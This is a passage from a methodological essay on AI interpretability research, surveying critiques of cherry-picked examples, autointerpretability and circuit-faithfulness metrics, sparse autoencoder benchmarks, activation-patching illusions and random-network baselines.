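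A model can also be a showcase example. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in their Goodfire model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai replied in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026) that these figures came from one model, and tested 23 other models or variants with the same 2.9% limit. The smallest model in Google's Gemma 3 family had to keep 37.9% of its neurons active and the largest 21.5%, compared with 7.8% for the Goodfire model. The comparison is inexact because the Goodfire model uses only some of its neurons for each token, and the 7.8% is a share of those. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them, with the largest Gemma 3 model needing about twenty times as many as the smallest.

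Other evidence favours the essay. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Because they counted cases rather than neurons or poles, this figure cannot confirm the 90%. One of their neurons adds the name "John" both in a prompt about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and in a prompt about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. This neuron seems to have two unrelated functions when judged by the text that activates it, but only one when judged by its output.

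Other researchers disagreed about how much the essay had shown. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of *MIT Technology Review*'s coverage, quotes several of them. Chris Potts of Stanford called the argument little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, put the share of top models' inner workings that anyone understands at under 0.01%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant change to the big picture. He also thinks it stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026).

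Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be right, because someone might be able to describe what most neurons respond to and still have almost no idea how billions of connections between them produce an answer. Cammarata himself said that some people had taken his claims too far. The claims have also reached potential buyers. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in this work while his company discussed buying Goodfire or working with it.

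### Casper's criticism

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper argued more broadly that many interpretability researchers judge an explanation by whether it looks right to them, and that authors usually invent their own tests, which lets them choose measures that make their method look good. If researchers compete by showing their best examples, the field will favour methods that do well in the best case, while safety work needs methods that do well in the average or worst case.

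Some of Casper's examples come from the same line of research as the car circuit. A well-known 2017 paper opened with strikingly clear pictures of what individual neurons in an image model respond to. Casper set them beside typical pictures from a public collection, which were much harder to interpret. He also criticised the 2020 paper that introduced the car circuit for picking a few circuits from an enormous number of possible ones without correcting for the size of the search. Cammarata, who co-wrote that paper, has now conceded that there were no other circuits like the car circuit.

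Casper thought researchers also select convenient tasks. One team had explained how GPT-2 small predicts the final name in sentences where, for example, Mary and John go shopping and John then hands some milk to someone. In their account, the model finds the names, discards any that appear twice, and outputs the one that is left. Casper wrote a story in which Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates, and Bob then gives the skates to someone. Only Alice is named once, so the rule would pick her, but the model correctly picked Charlie. The team had explained how the model completes the sentences they tested, but not its general ability.

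Critics can cherry-pick bad papers, just as authors can cherry-pick good features. To avoid this, Casper searched for "interpretability" in the paper titles from the most recent NeurIPS (a leading AI conference) for which he could get a full list of papers. He found four papers and judged that none had tested its method in a way that would persuade an engineer. In one, the authors had simply called their results "obviously better". He said he had not tried several search rules in order to pick the most damning.

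Anyone can repeat that search, but it supports only a modest conclusion. Even if the four papers were a random sample, four out of four would be compatible with a true rate as low as 40%. Casper was the only judge, and his criterion was practical usefulness, which a paper can fail even if its examples are representative. He also admitted to putting the most favorable examples in the first figures of his own papers.

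His own benchmark is an example of what he wanted instead. He and his colleagues planted 12 hidden triggers in an image model and measured how often each of nine interpretability methods helped people identify each trigger in a multiple-choice test. They published all 108 results, including those for methods that hardly helped. Even the better methods had an average success rate below 50%.

### When one example is enough

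Lindsey and colleagues defend their case studies as "existence proofs", meaning evidence that a particular mechanism operates in a particular context. They compare their method to a microscope, which is valuable for the discoveries it makes possible. This is a good defence of a modest claim, since one well-tested poem is enough to disprove the belief that language models never choose a rhyme in advance. An example can also teach a method, as a worked problem in a textbook does, without being representative.

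An existence proof still has to meet two conditions. The example must pass a direct test, as the Dallas example did when the model answered "Sacramento". On Cammarata's account, the car circuit would have failed such a test. The search must also be small enough, or the effect strong enough, that the example is unlikely to be a coincidence. The team in the invented demonstration searched 16,384 features, so it can't say that even one useful feature exists until it has tested its candidates on new data. An existence claim may therefore also need to include the number of candidates searched.

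One example cannot show that a behaviour is common or that a tool is reliable. A company that wants to catch deceptive behaviour needs to know how often the tool misses it, and successful examples cannot show that, however many are presented. Authors should also check their verb tenses, because it is easy to change "the model planned the rhyme in this poem" to "the model plans its rhymes", which is a claim about all poems.

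### Rules for displaying examples

1. State the denominator, including what the authors counted, how they chose the cases and who decided which ones succeeded. "We traced 80 prompts written before the study began, and two of us agreed that 20 of the graphs made sense" is enough.
2. Put a random sample beside the curated one, in the same format. Draw it by computer from everything the claim covers, including features that never fire. With 30 random features, readers can distinguish a dictionary in which 90% are clear from one in which half are.
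3. Show some failures in full, such as a graph that nobody could read or a feature with no sensible label, and say what went wrong if the reason is known. Other teams can then learn where the method stops working.
4. Remeasure every showcased case on fresh data and lead with the new score. In the worked example, the authors would expect to report about 0.72 and mention the original 0.95 as the score that got the feature chosen.

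## What the metrics measure and what they are taken to prove

A score can replicate on new data and still measure something other than what researchers claim it does. Researchers define "interpretable" and "faithful" in several ways, so a result can look strong under one definition and weak under another.

### Scores for feature descriptions

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* compares four kinds of autointerpretability score. For each, a language model called the scorer receives a feature's description but not its activations.

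In simulation, the scorer predicts how strongly the feature fires on each token, and the score is the correlation between predictions and real activations. In detection, the scorer predicts whether each whole passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, the researchers mark some tokens in a passage, and the scorer decides whether they are the ones that fit the description. In purity, the scorer rates whether passages contain the described concept. The score is high if passages with the concept activate the feature more strongly than the others.

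| Metric | Type of score | Chance level | What a high score can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Correlation, from −1 to 1 | 0 | Predictions that are all far too high or too low |
| Detection | AUROC over passages | 0.5 | A description that picks the right passages but the wrong tokens |
| Fuzzing | AUROC over marked tokens | 0.5 | Firing in kinds of passage that the test leaves out |
| Purity | Average precision over ranked passages | The share of passages with the concept | A feature that fires on everything, and only slightly more on the concept |

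A score of 0.6 would be respectable for simulation but poor for detection. For purity it could be either, depending on how many of the passages contain the concept. All four metrics compare a description with activations, so none of them can show that the feature affects the model's output.

A metric's definition can be inconsistent even within one paper. The main text of *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* describes simulation as a prediction for each token, but the printed prompt has the model give one number per text. An appendix describes fuzzing as hiding tokens, but the fuzzing prompt marks them. The same appendix describes purity as needing no language model, yet includes a language model prompt for it. Readers can spot these differences only because the paper includes its prompts.

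### Logits, probabilities and right answers

Patching experiments need a measure of how far the output changed, such as the logit difference. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. In the indirect-object task, GPT-2 small has to predict that John hands the milk to Mary. The logit difference is the logit of the right name (Mary) minus that of the wrong one (John), which equals the logarithm of the odds between them. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) reports an average difference of about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1.

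If a patch halves the logit difference between "Mary" and the wrong name, from 3.5 to 1.75, it removes half of the model's preference by that metric. The probability of "Mary", counting only the two names, drops from 97% to 85%. The model still answers "Mary", so its accuracy doesn't change. An author could report the same patch as a 50% effect, a 12-point drop in probability or no effect.

The logit difference compares only the two names, so it can miss a patch that makes the model output "the" instead. KL divergence, which compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens, would detect that change, but it also includes changes unrelated to the task. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) chose the logit difference for *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, based on earlier experiments, but noted that no choice is perfect.

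Rounding errors can also distort KL divergence scores. Most connections in a model barely matter, so their scores are close to zero, and a rounding error can be larger than the score itself. It can even make the score negative, which is impossible in theory. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) scored 32,477 connections in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, 19.3% of the scores were negative or off by more than 10%, compared with 81.4% in one 16-bit format. The 32-bit arithmetic preserved the ranking of connections but the 16-bit format did not, so authors should state the precision they used.

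### Circuit faithfulness

Faithfulness measures how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour on a task when researchers ablate everything outside it, overwriting those activations to remove information about the input. Completeness measures whether the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task. A circuit can be faithful but incomplete if it omits a backup component that does the same job as one it includes. The whole model is trivially faithful and complete, so neither score means much unless the paper also reports the circuit's size.

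Mueller and colleagues define faithfulness as

*f* = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(model) − *m*(nothing))

where *m* is the logit difference and "nothing" is the model with every component ablated. The researchers who found the indirect-object circuit used a simpler version. They divided the circuit's logit difference by the model's.

Even the simpler version leaves a choice open. Suppose a circuit gives these logit differences on four prompts:

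| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 150% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 120% |
| 3 | 2.0 | −1.0 | −50% |
| 4 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −100% |
| Average | 2.5 | 2.25 | 30% |

If the authors average the logit differences and then divide, the circuit recovers 2.25 / 2.5, or 90%. If they divide for each prompt and then average the shares, it recovers 30%. The circuit gives the wrong name a higher logit on prompts 3 and 4, so it picks the right name half the time, the rate expected by chance. The 90% figure doesn't show this because the circuit overshoots on the first two prompts, which offsets the errors in the average. The 30% figure has a drawback too, since it gives prompt 4, where the full model barely favors the right name, as much weight as prompt 1.

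Whether overshooting is a fault depends on the goal. A circuit that recovers 150% is good for finding the components that help with a task but bad for reproducing the model. Mueller and colleagues therefore split faithfulness into two metrics, each averaged over circuits of many sizes. The first uses *f* itself, and higher is better. The second uses the distance |1 − *f*|, and 0 is best. A method whose circuits all have *f* = 1.3 and one whose circuits all have *f* = 0.7 both get 0.3 on the second metric, but they get 1.3 and 0.7 on the first.

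Scores for published circuits show the same sensitivity. The original team reported that the indirect-object circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders retested it in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024) and got scores from below 0% to above 100%, depending on how they ablated the rest of the model. The original team had replaced activations with their average over similar prompts. Using activations from a single other prompt instead lowered the score, as did ablating at every token position. Cutting individual connections instead of whole components raised it. The version of the test closest to the original team's hypothesis gave a median score well above 100%.

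The result also depended on the order of averaging and dividing. Dividing first gave a higher figure for the real circuit but a lower one for the invented example. Scores on a few prompts reached tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues also compared the procedures of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same.

Different ablations can measure different things, so when two scores disagree, neither is necessarily wrong. Miller and colleagues tested this on tiny networks that other researchers had built from known programs. In one network, a certain connection carries only the positions of the tokens. Replacing its activation with zeros breaks the network by deleting that information, so the connection belongs in the circuit. Replacing it with the activation from another input changes nothing, because the positions are the same, so the connection can be left out. Three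 circuit-finding algorithms, all based on the second kind of ablation, looked perfect when judged against the circuit without the connection but flawed when judged against the circuit that includes it.

The choice of metric can also change which circuit researchers select. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of circuits of the same size that the same method had found. Faithfulness measured by KL divergence favoured the worse circuit in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. That is much better than chance, but a team that selects circuits by faithfulness alone will sometimes discard the better one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out that many studies also make the test easier to pass. They claim that specific connections matter, but they leave all the outgoing connections of the circuit's components intact during testing, including ones the circuit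 doesn't contain.

### Are SAE benchmarks reliable?

People who design new SAEs usually compare them on SAEBench, a standard suite of tests. Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so every SAEBench test is indirect. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) checked six of the tests and found that two should not be used at all.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains probes to recognise different classes, such as professions. It then switches off the SAE features that matter most to one probe and checks whether the other probes still work. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a probe on biased data, such as a dataset in which all the doctors are men, and measures how much of the bias disappears when the features most associated with gender are switched off.

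Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. The autointerpretability score averaged 0.839, and a difference of 0.016 between two single runs was enough to be reliable. One version of TPP averaged 0.094 and needed a difference of 0.083, so almost any difference between two SAEs could be noise. Chanin then tested SAEs at different points in training. With 500 features switched off, TPP and SCR scores both fell as training went on, which would mean that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

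To check the tests against a known answer, Chanin generated artificial activations from 16,384 known features and trained 35 SAEs on them. He also built a perfect SAE by hand. On SCR at its usual setting, the perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. TPP scores had a correlation of −0.03 with how well the SAEs recovered the true features. Sparse probing, which measures how well a probe works when it can use only a few SAE features, did better. But nearly every SAE scored above 0.99 on its simplest tasks, while the SAEs' true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, with 1 being perfect.

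The metrics were least reliable for comparing slight variations on one design, which is the comparison designers usually make. Chanin trained four variants with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 metrics distinguished the variants better than chance, and four of those measure only reconstruction. On several others, the best-scoring variant changed with each seed. A claim that a new SAE narrowly beats an old one therefore needs several training runs of both.

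Chanin could not test autointerpretability on the artificial data because it needs real text, and he did the training comparisons on a single language model. The average autointerpretability score can be stable even though scores for individual features are unreliable, because errors tend to cancel when researchers average over many features. A stable average therefore supports a claim about the whole SAE, but not about a single feature shown as an example. Random baselines can also sometimes match the average score.

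### Interpretability and steering

Authors often assume that if people can understand a feature, they can use it to control the model. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* by training 90 SAEs on three language models, with five designs and six levels of sparsity. They checked whether ranking the SAEs by interpretability score gave the same order as ranking them by steering score.

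The interpretability score is a version of the detection score, which is the share of passages that the scorer sorts correctly. Wang and colleagues call this average precision, but their formula is for accuracy. For steering, a language model gives the output three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the intended concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so output that mentions cake in every sentence but ignores the question scores 0.

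The rankings agreed only weakly, with a Kendall coefficient of about 0.30. This coefficient is the share of pairs that the two scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. So the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering in about 65% of the 4,005 pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and disappeared among those with the most active features.

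Wang and colleagues then selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token, which improved steering by about 52% over the best earlier selection method. Among these features, interpretability was no longer linked to steering performance.

Some of the weakness may be noise, since SAEBench scores barely separate similar SAEs. The study also compared averages for whole SAEs. Steering is only one use of a feature, and an auditor who reads features to look for signs of deception may depend much more on good descriptions. But an author who wants to claim better control still has to test steering separately, even with a high autointerpretability score.

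### When a patch creates its own effect

Causal claims raise a further problem, because a patch can change the output through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues showed how this happens when researchers patch a single direction instead of a whole component. If *a* and *b* are the activations from two runs and *v* is a direction of length 1, patching from the first run into the second gives

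patched activation = *b* + (*a*·*v* − *b*·*v*) *v*

Only the part of the activation that lies along *v* changes.

Their smallest example is a network with one input *x*, three hidden units and one output. The units hold (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the network copies its input. The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second would affect the output if it were nonzero, but it is dormant, meaning that it is always 0. Only the third unit carries the input to the output.

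An input of 1 gives (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Patching the third unit from the second run into the first gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Patching only the first or only the second unit leaves the output at 1. But patching along the diagonal between these two units splits the first unit's difference of 4 equally between them, which gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch moves information from the disconnected first unit into the dormant second unit. Someone who looked only at the output would conclude that the diagonal direction carries the input, although the network does not normally use that direction.

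Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They searched a block of neurons that earlier work had found unimportant for the indirect-object task, looking for a direction that, when patched, makes the model act as if the two names had swapped places. Patching the best direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, but patching the entire block slightly increased it. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction, the effect fell to 13.5%. In the same test, the effect of a direction in the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to, fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%, so the test doesn't reject every direction.

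Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who had developed the search method that Makelov and colleagues used, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that these effects are a normal result of how networks spread information across many neurons. Activations naturally vary in directions that don't affect the next step, so a direction can have a disconnected part and still be good.

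They argue that even the third unit of the small network fails the test. Raising the third unit by 2 while lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so part of the third unit's direction counts as disconnected. When they removed that part, the patched output was only 1.8 instead of 5. But they left the remaining direction shorter than length 1, and the patching formula requires length 1. They expect rescaling it to widen the gap, but rescaling brings the output to the full 5. The diagonal direction also gives 5 when treated this way, so the test cannot separate the two directions in such a small network. Makelov and colleagues had already called the distinction artificial in this example, because a change of coordinates swaps the roles of the directions.

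The second disagreement is about metrics. Patching the suspect direction in GPT-2 small reduced the logit difference by almost half but changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Wu, Geiger and colleagues interpret the 4.2% as a failure to find anything. They note that a probability that falls from 0.505 to 0.5025 also halves the logit difference. Makelov and colleagues had defended the logit difference in their original paper. They argued that several components often contribute to the same task, so one that supplies half of the shift matters, and three like it would change the answer.

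Both sides accept that the patch has an effect, but they disagree about whether it reveals something the model normally uses. A paper can therefore claim that patching a direction changes the output, but it needs more evidence to claim that the model stores the information there. It should at least report the effect of patching the whole component, the effect of patching the direction without its disconnected part, and both the logit difference and the share of answers that changed.

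### Features that depend on the dictionary

A related problem arises when an author writes that a model "uses the feature for" some concept, which implies that an SAE feature is one of the model's own units. Lin and Liu cite experiments by Leask and colleagues (2025), who trained SAEs of different sizes on the same model. About a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one, and the larger SAE's features could often be broken down into combinations of the smaller one's. Chanin cites another study in which SAEs that differed only in their random seed shared about 30% of their features.

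There may be no single correct list of features (a "canonical dictionary") that every good SAE would find. A feature can still predict behaviour or steer the model without being on such a list. But an author who has trained only one SAE should write "a feature in this SAE" instead of "the model's feature".

### Lin and Liu's audit

Lin and Liu argue that interpretability papers often report a metric where they should state an assumption. For example, high faithfulness shows that a circuit reproduces the model's output, but the causal claim also requires that the patch left parallel pathways dormant, which faithfulness does not establish. Their May 2026 audit judged papers on four points. One coder searched the main text of ten papers, and two coders then judged thirty papers independently.

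| Question | Result for the ten papers | Agreement on the thirty (κ) |
|---|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim, and on what basis? | 8 implied one; 2 stated one without a basis | 0.56 |
| Does the paper state its identification assumptions? | 0 in a dedicated section; 6 in part; 4 not at all | 0.26 |
| Does it run a test that could prove an assumption wrong? | 0 ran a test; 3 ran a partial check; 7 did neither | 0.52 |
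| Does a metric stand in for an assumption? | 5 yes; 3 in part; 2 no | 0.43 |

None of the thirty papers had a dedicated assumptions section, and between 19 and 26 used a metric in place of an assumption, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements. The two papers that kept metrics and assumptions separate were both critiques of methods. Cohen's κ measures agreement between coders beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

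The audit of thirty papers is weaker evidence than it seems from these numbers. The coders read only abstracts and publication details, so the count of zero is little guide to what the full papers contain. They agreed only 57% of the time on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, and when another coder went over the thirty papers, κ with the earlier labels was 0.08. Lin and Liu take the low agreement as support for their case, because clear statements would have been easy to recognise, but ambiguous coding rules would also produce low agreement. Their argument doesn't rest on the count, though, because a causal claim depends on its assumptions regardless of how many papers state them.

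They propose five requirements for papers that make causal claims:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association.
2. If it is causal, name the strategy that supports it, such as activation patching.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, run a test that could prove it wrong, show how the conclusions change if it fails, or say what finding would count against it.
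5. Discuss what would remain of the conclusions if the key assumptions failed.

Lin and Liu apply this to the indirect-object circuit. The abstract would make a causal claim based on activation patching, and the main text would list the three assumptions behind activation patching, with the logit difference as the output metric. The original team would then test two of them, that the circuit contains every pathway the model uses for the task and that patching doesn't activate a parallel one. Lin and Liu fault the team for never addressing the parallel-pathway problem, which is unfair, because Makelov and colleagues described it only later. Still, disclosure would have shown readers in 2023 which assumption to challenge, and the team might have reported how much the 87% changed under other ablations.

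They also address the objection that interpretability is engineering, not causal science. They reply that the rules apply only to papers that use causal language, and that other authors can describe their results without it. This could encourage authors to delete the word "causes" and let readers infer the causal claim. They answer the objection that formal assumptions are premature in a young field by saying that their rules don't impose any particular causal framework, and that authors' experiments already rely on these assumptions whether or not they write them down.

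The third objection is that authors would paste in standard paragraphs. Lin and Liu offer templates for each method and ask reviewers to tell real assumptions and tests from empty ones. But an author can meet their fourth requirement by naming a finding that would refute the claim, without looking for that finding. For the indirect-object circuit, one sentence about parallel pathways could be enough, and a reviewer would have to know the method well to ask for the experiment.

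## Comparison with random models and simple baselines

An autointerpretability score of 0.87 is far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, but researchers have also obtained it from an SAE whose directions they forced to stay close to random ones. To judge a score, readers need to know what score the same method gets on a null model, a comparison system where the claimed finding should not appear. They also need to know whether a simpler method would have done as well.

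In a well-known example from neuroscience, researchers in 2009 put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotional content. The analysis tested many places at once and did not correct for those that would pass by chance. The position paper *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for any case in which a full analysis of a system known to lack the relevant mechanism still returns an explanation.

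In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues gave image classifiers random weights and found that some saliency maps still looked plausible. Those maps could not have shown what the network had learned, because a network with random weights has learned nothing.

### SAEs trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar check on SAEs. They took Pythia, a family of open-weight language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

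- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before any training
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept (the vectors that represent each token at the input)
- a control, in which the trained model receives fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that a word never looks the same twice

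Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the activation had dimensions, and 32 of them could be active at once. The team drew 100 features at random from each SAE, had a language model describe them, and scored the descriptions mainly by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, and only the noise control scored near chance. The random versions' reconstruction scores were also closer to the trained model's than to the control's. The gap in autointerpretability scores between trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models, which fits an earlier Anthropic finding that these scores separate trained from random single-layer networks.

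The features themselves differed between the trained and random networks. One feature from a random network fired on "Stark", whether the text was about Tony Stark, a lighting company called Stark Raving Solutions or the Mississippi town of Starkville. The language model described it as nouns for people or entities with authority over something. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract ideas. In the random networks it stayed low. A feature that fires on one word is easy to describe, so a dictionary of such features can get a good average score.

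### SAEs with random parts

The network can also be real and the SAE partly random. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, began with artificial data for which they knew the right answer. They drew 3,200 random directions **f**ᵢ in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation as

**x** = Σ *bᵢ cᵢ* **f**ᵢ

where *bᵢ* is 1 if feature *i* is active and 0 otherwise, and *cᵢ* is its strength. About 20 features were active at a time. The team then trained four SAE designs with exactly 3,200 features and a target of 20 active ones, so nothing about the size of the dictionary stood in the way of a perfect result.

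When all 3,200 features were equally common, three of the four designs reached a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of about 0.67 but recovered almost none of the features. One of the three, BatchTopK, had a close match (a cosine similarity above 0.8) for only 3 features. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9%. The team then made some features much more common than others, as they are in real models. All four designs reached an FVE of about 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7% to 9%.

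The result is less bad than it seems, because the features those three designs found were almost all among the most common. In this experiment, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings, so an SAE that finds them captures much of what is in a typical activation. But it would be of little use for finding a rare feature, such as one for a behaviour that the model shows once in 100,000 tokens.

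For real activations, where nobody knows the true features, Korznikov and colleagues built three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** the feature directions in the decoder are random and never change. Training adjusts only the encoder.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. Training adjusts the encoder freely.
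- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's weights are random and never change, which fixes what each feature responds to. Training adjusts the firing thresholds and the decoder.

The team trained all of them on 500 million tokens, with the same data and settings as ordinary SAEs. These are the results for BatchTopK on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google:

| SAE | FVE | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
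|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The sparse probes could each use only one feature, and guessing scores 0.5. For causal editing, the researchers copy some feature values from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris". After a good edit, the model outputs Japan as the country Paris is in, but still outputs French as the language Parisians speak.

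The abstract reports that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. Each baseline figure is the best score by any baseline on that metric. The 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one, and no single baseline did as well on all three metrics. The team compared trained and frozen SAEs across two models, with three seeds of each SAE. The trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three seeds, the remaining comparisons can't show that the two are equal.

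Editing scores should be compared with a baseline of about 0.5, the score expected from an edit that does nothing. The score averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone, and an edit that does nothing always fails at the first and succeeds at the second. In Llama 3 8B, one frozen decoder with an FVE of 0 and chance-level probing accuracy scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. The frozen decoder's 0.55 in the table is therefore close to the score for an edit with no effect, although the soft-frozen decoder's 0.73 is a real match for the trained SAE.

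The soft-frozen SAE is also less random than it sounds, because a direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any other direction that training favours. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given true feature falling within the permitted range of any starting point is below 10⁻³¹⁵, but a partial match is still possible. Their better evidence is that raising the minimum cosine to 0.95 lowered scores only slightly, from 0.66 to 0.64 on probing and from 0.73 to 0.68 on editing.

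Interpretability scores depend on when a feature fires, and the soft-frozen SAE can learn this freely. Freezing the encoder is a stricter test, and only about 30% of features then scored above 0.7. The study therefore shows that an SAE can keep most of its score when a large part of it is random or nearly so, but it doesn't show that training adds nothing. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of the metrics, not a verdict on SAEs. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design train all three baselines alongside it, use several seeds where possible, and report the gap on each metric. One SAE took about 12 hours to train on a single GPU, so most teams working on small models could follow this recommendation.

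### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues more broadly that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, because they infer it from a limited sample of inputs and measurements. They should give it a margin of error and test it against other hypotheses. One is that a network with random weights would have produced the same result. Others are that the same result would appear after shuffling the labels, randomising only one block of layers, rotating the activations at random, or using a checkpoint from partway through training.

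The test itself is simple. Researchers run the whole method on the real system and on *B* null versions, and calculate

*p* = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the real one) / (*B* + 1)

Twenty null versions are enough for a *p*-value below 0.05, since 1/21 is about 0.048.

The team in the invented demonstration could use a permutation test, in which the null versions have shuffled labels. To test feature 9041, which has a correlation of 0.39 with bad answers, the team would shuffle the labels "made-up" and "genuine" among the 340 answers, search all 16,384 features again and record the highest correlation. It would do this 99 times. Reading 20 features by hand after each shuffle is impractical, so the team would use the top-scoring one, which makes the test slightly stricter.

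If the features are roughly independent, the best of them will reach a correlation of about 0.2 on shuffled labels. Probably none of the 99 shuffles will reach 0.39, which would give *p* = 1/100. If feature 9041 had a correlation of only 0.2, most of the shuffles would match it, even though a standard test on that feature alone would give *p* < 0.001. The standard test doesn't account for the feature having been picked as the best of many, which is the mistake the salmon study exposed.

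Passing this test shows that the feature is linked to made-up references in these answers, but not that the model learned to represent them. Perhaps the model invents references mostly when asked about obscure fields, and the feature responds to the names of those fields. The team would need to compare the model with random networks to check that, and the paper shows how much difference this can make. Probes at every layer of BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random copies.

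A third experiment tested whether Pythia represents where places are. A probe on the embeddings alone predicted about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude. Passing the embeddings through random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer, while passing them through the trained layers instead raised it slightly. The final trained layers outperform the random ones, so the model adds something, but a reader who saw only the final figure would conclude that those layers had produced information that was mostly in the embeddings.

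Even when a result beats every null model, other explanations may fit the data equally well. Suppose a network copies its input *X* (0 or 1) to two units, *A* and *B*, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit with only *A* reproduces the output perfectly, as does one with only *B* or one with both. More data won't show which is right, because all three fit exactly, but interventions can help. If researchers set *A* to 0 when *X* is 1, the real network still outputs 1, while the circuit with only *A* outputs 0. The paper calls this lack of a unique explanation non-identifiability and considers it a deeper problem than random false alarms. It recommends that authors report every explanation that fits, instead of choosing one.

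The paper exempts exploratory work meant to find hypotheses, and points out that many null models require no more than one extra run of the network. That is true for a probe, but a proper random-network test of an SAE requires training a new SAE on every random copy. At 12 hours each, 20 copies would take ten days on one GPU. Most teams will have to use two or three copies and report the gap between the trained and random networks without a *p*-value.

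### Replies to the random baselines

One reply is that random networks preserve structure from their input. Suppose a layer's input is a sum of a few word features, *x* = *Dz*, where *z* lists the feature strengths and *D* holds their directions. A random layer that multiplies *x* by a matrix *W* gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*. The directions change, but the same few features are active with the same strengths. An SAE trained on the result can recover them correctly, so the "Stark" feature does detect "Stark". Heap and colleagues make this argument themselves and show with small experiments that it may extend to layers with non-linear steps. On this view, the high scores on random networks are accurate, and the mistake is to attribute such scores to what the model learned.

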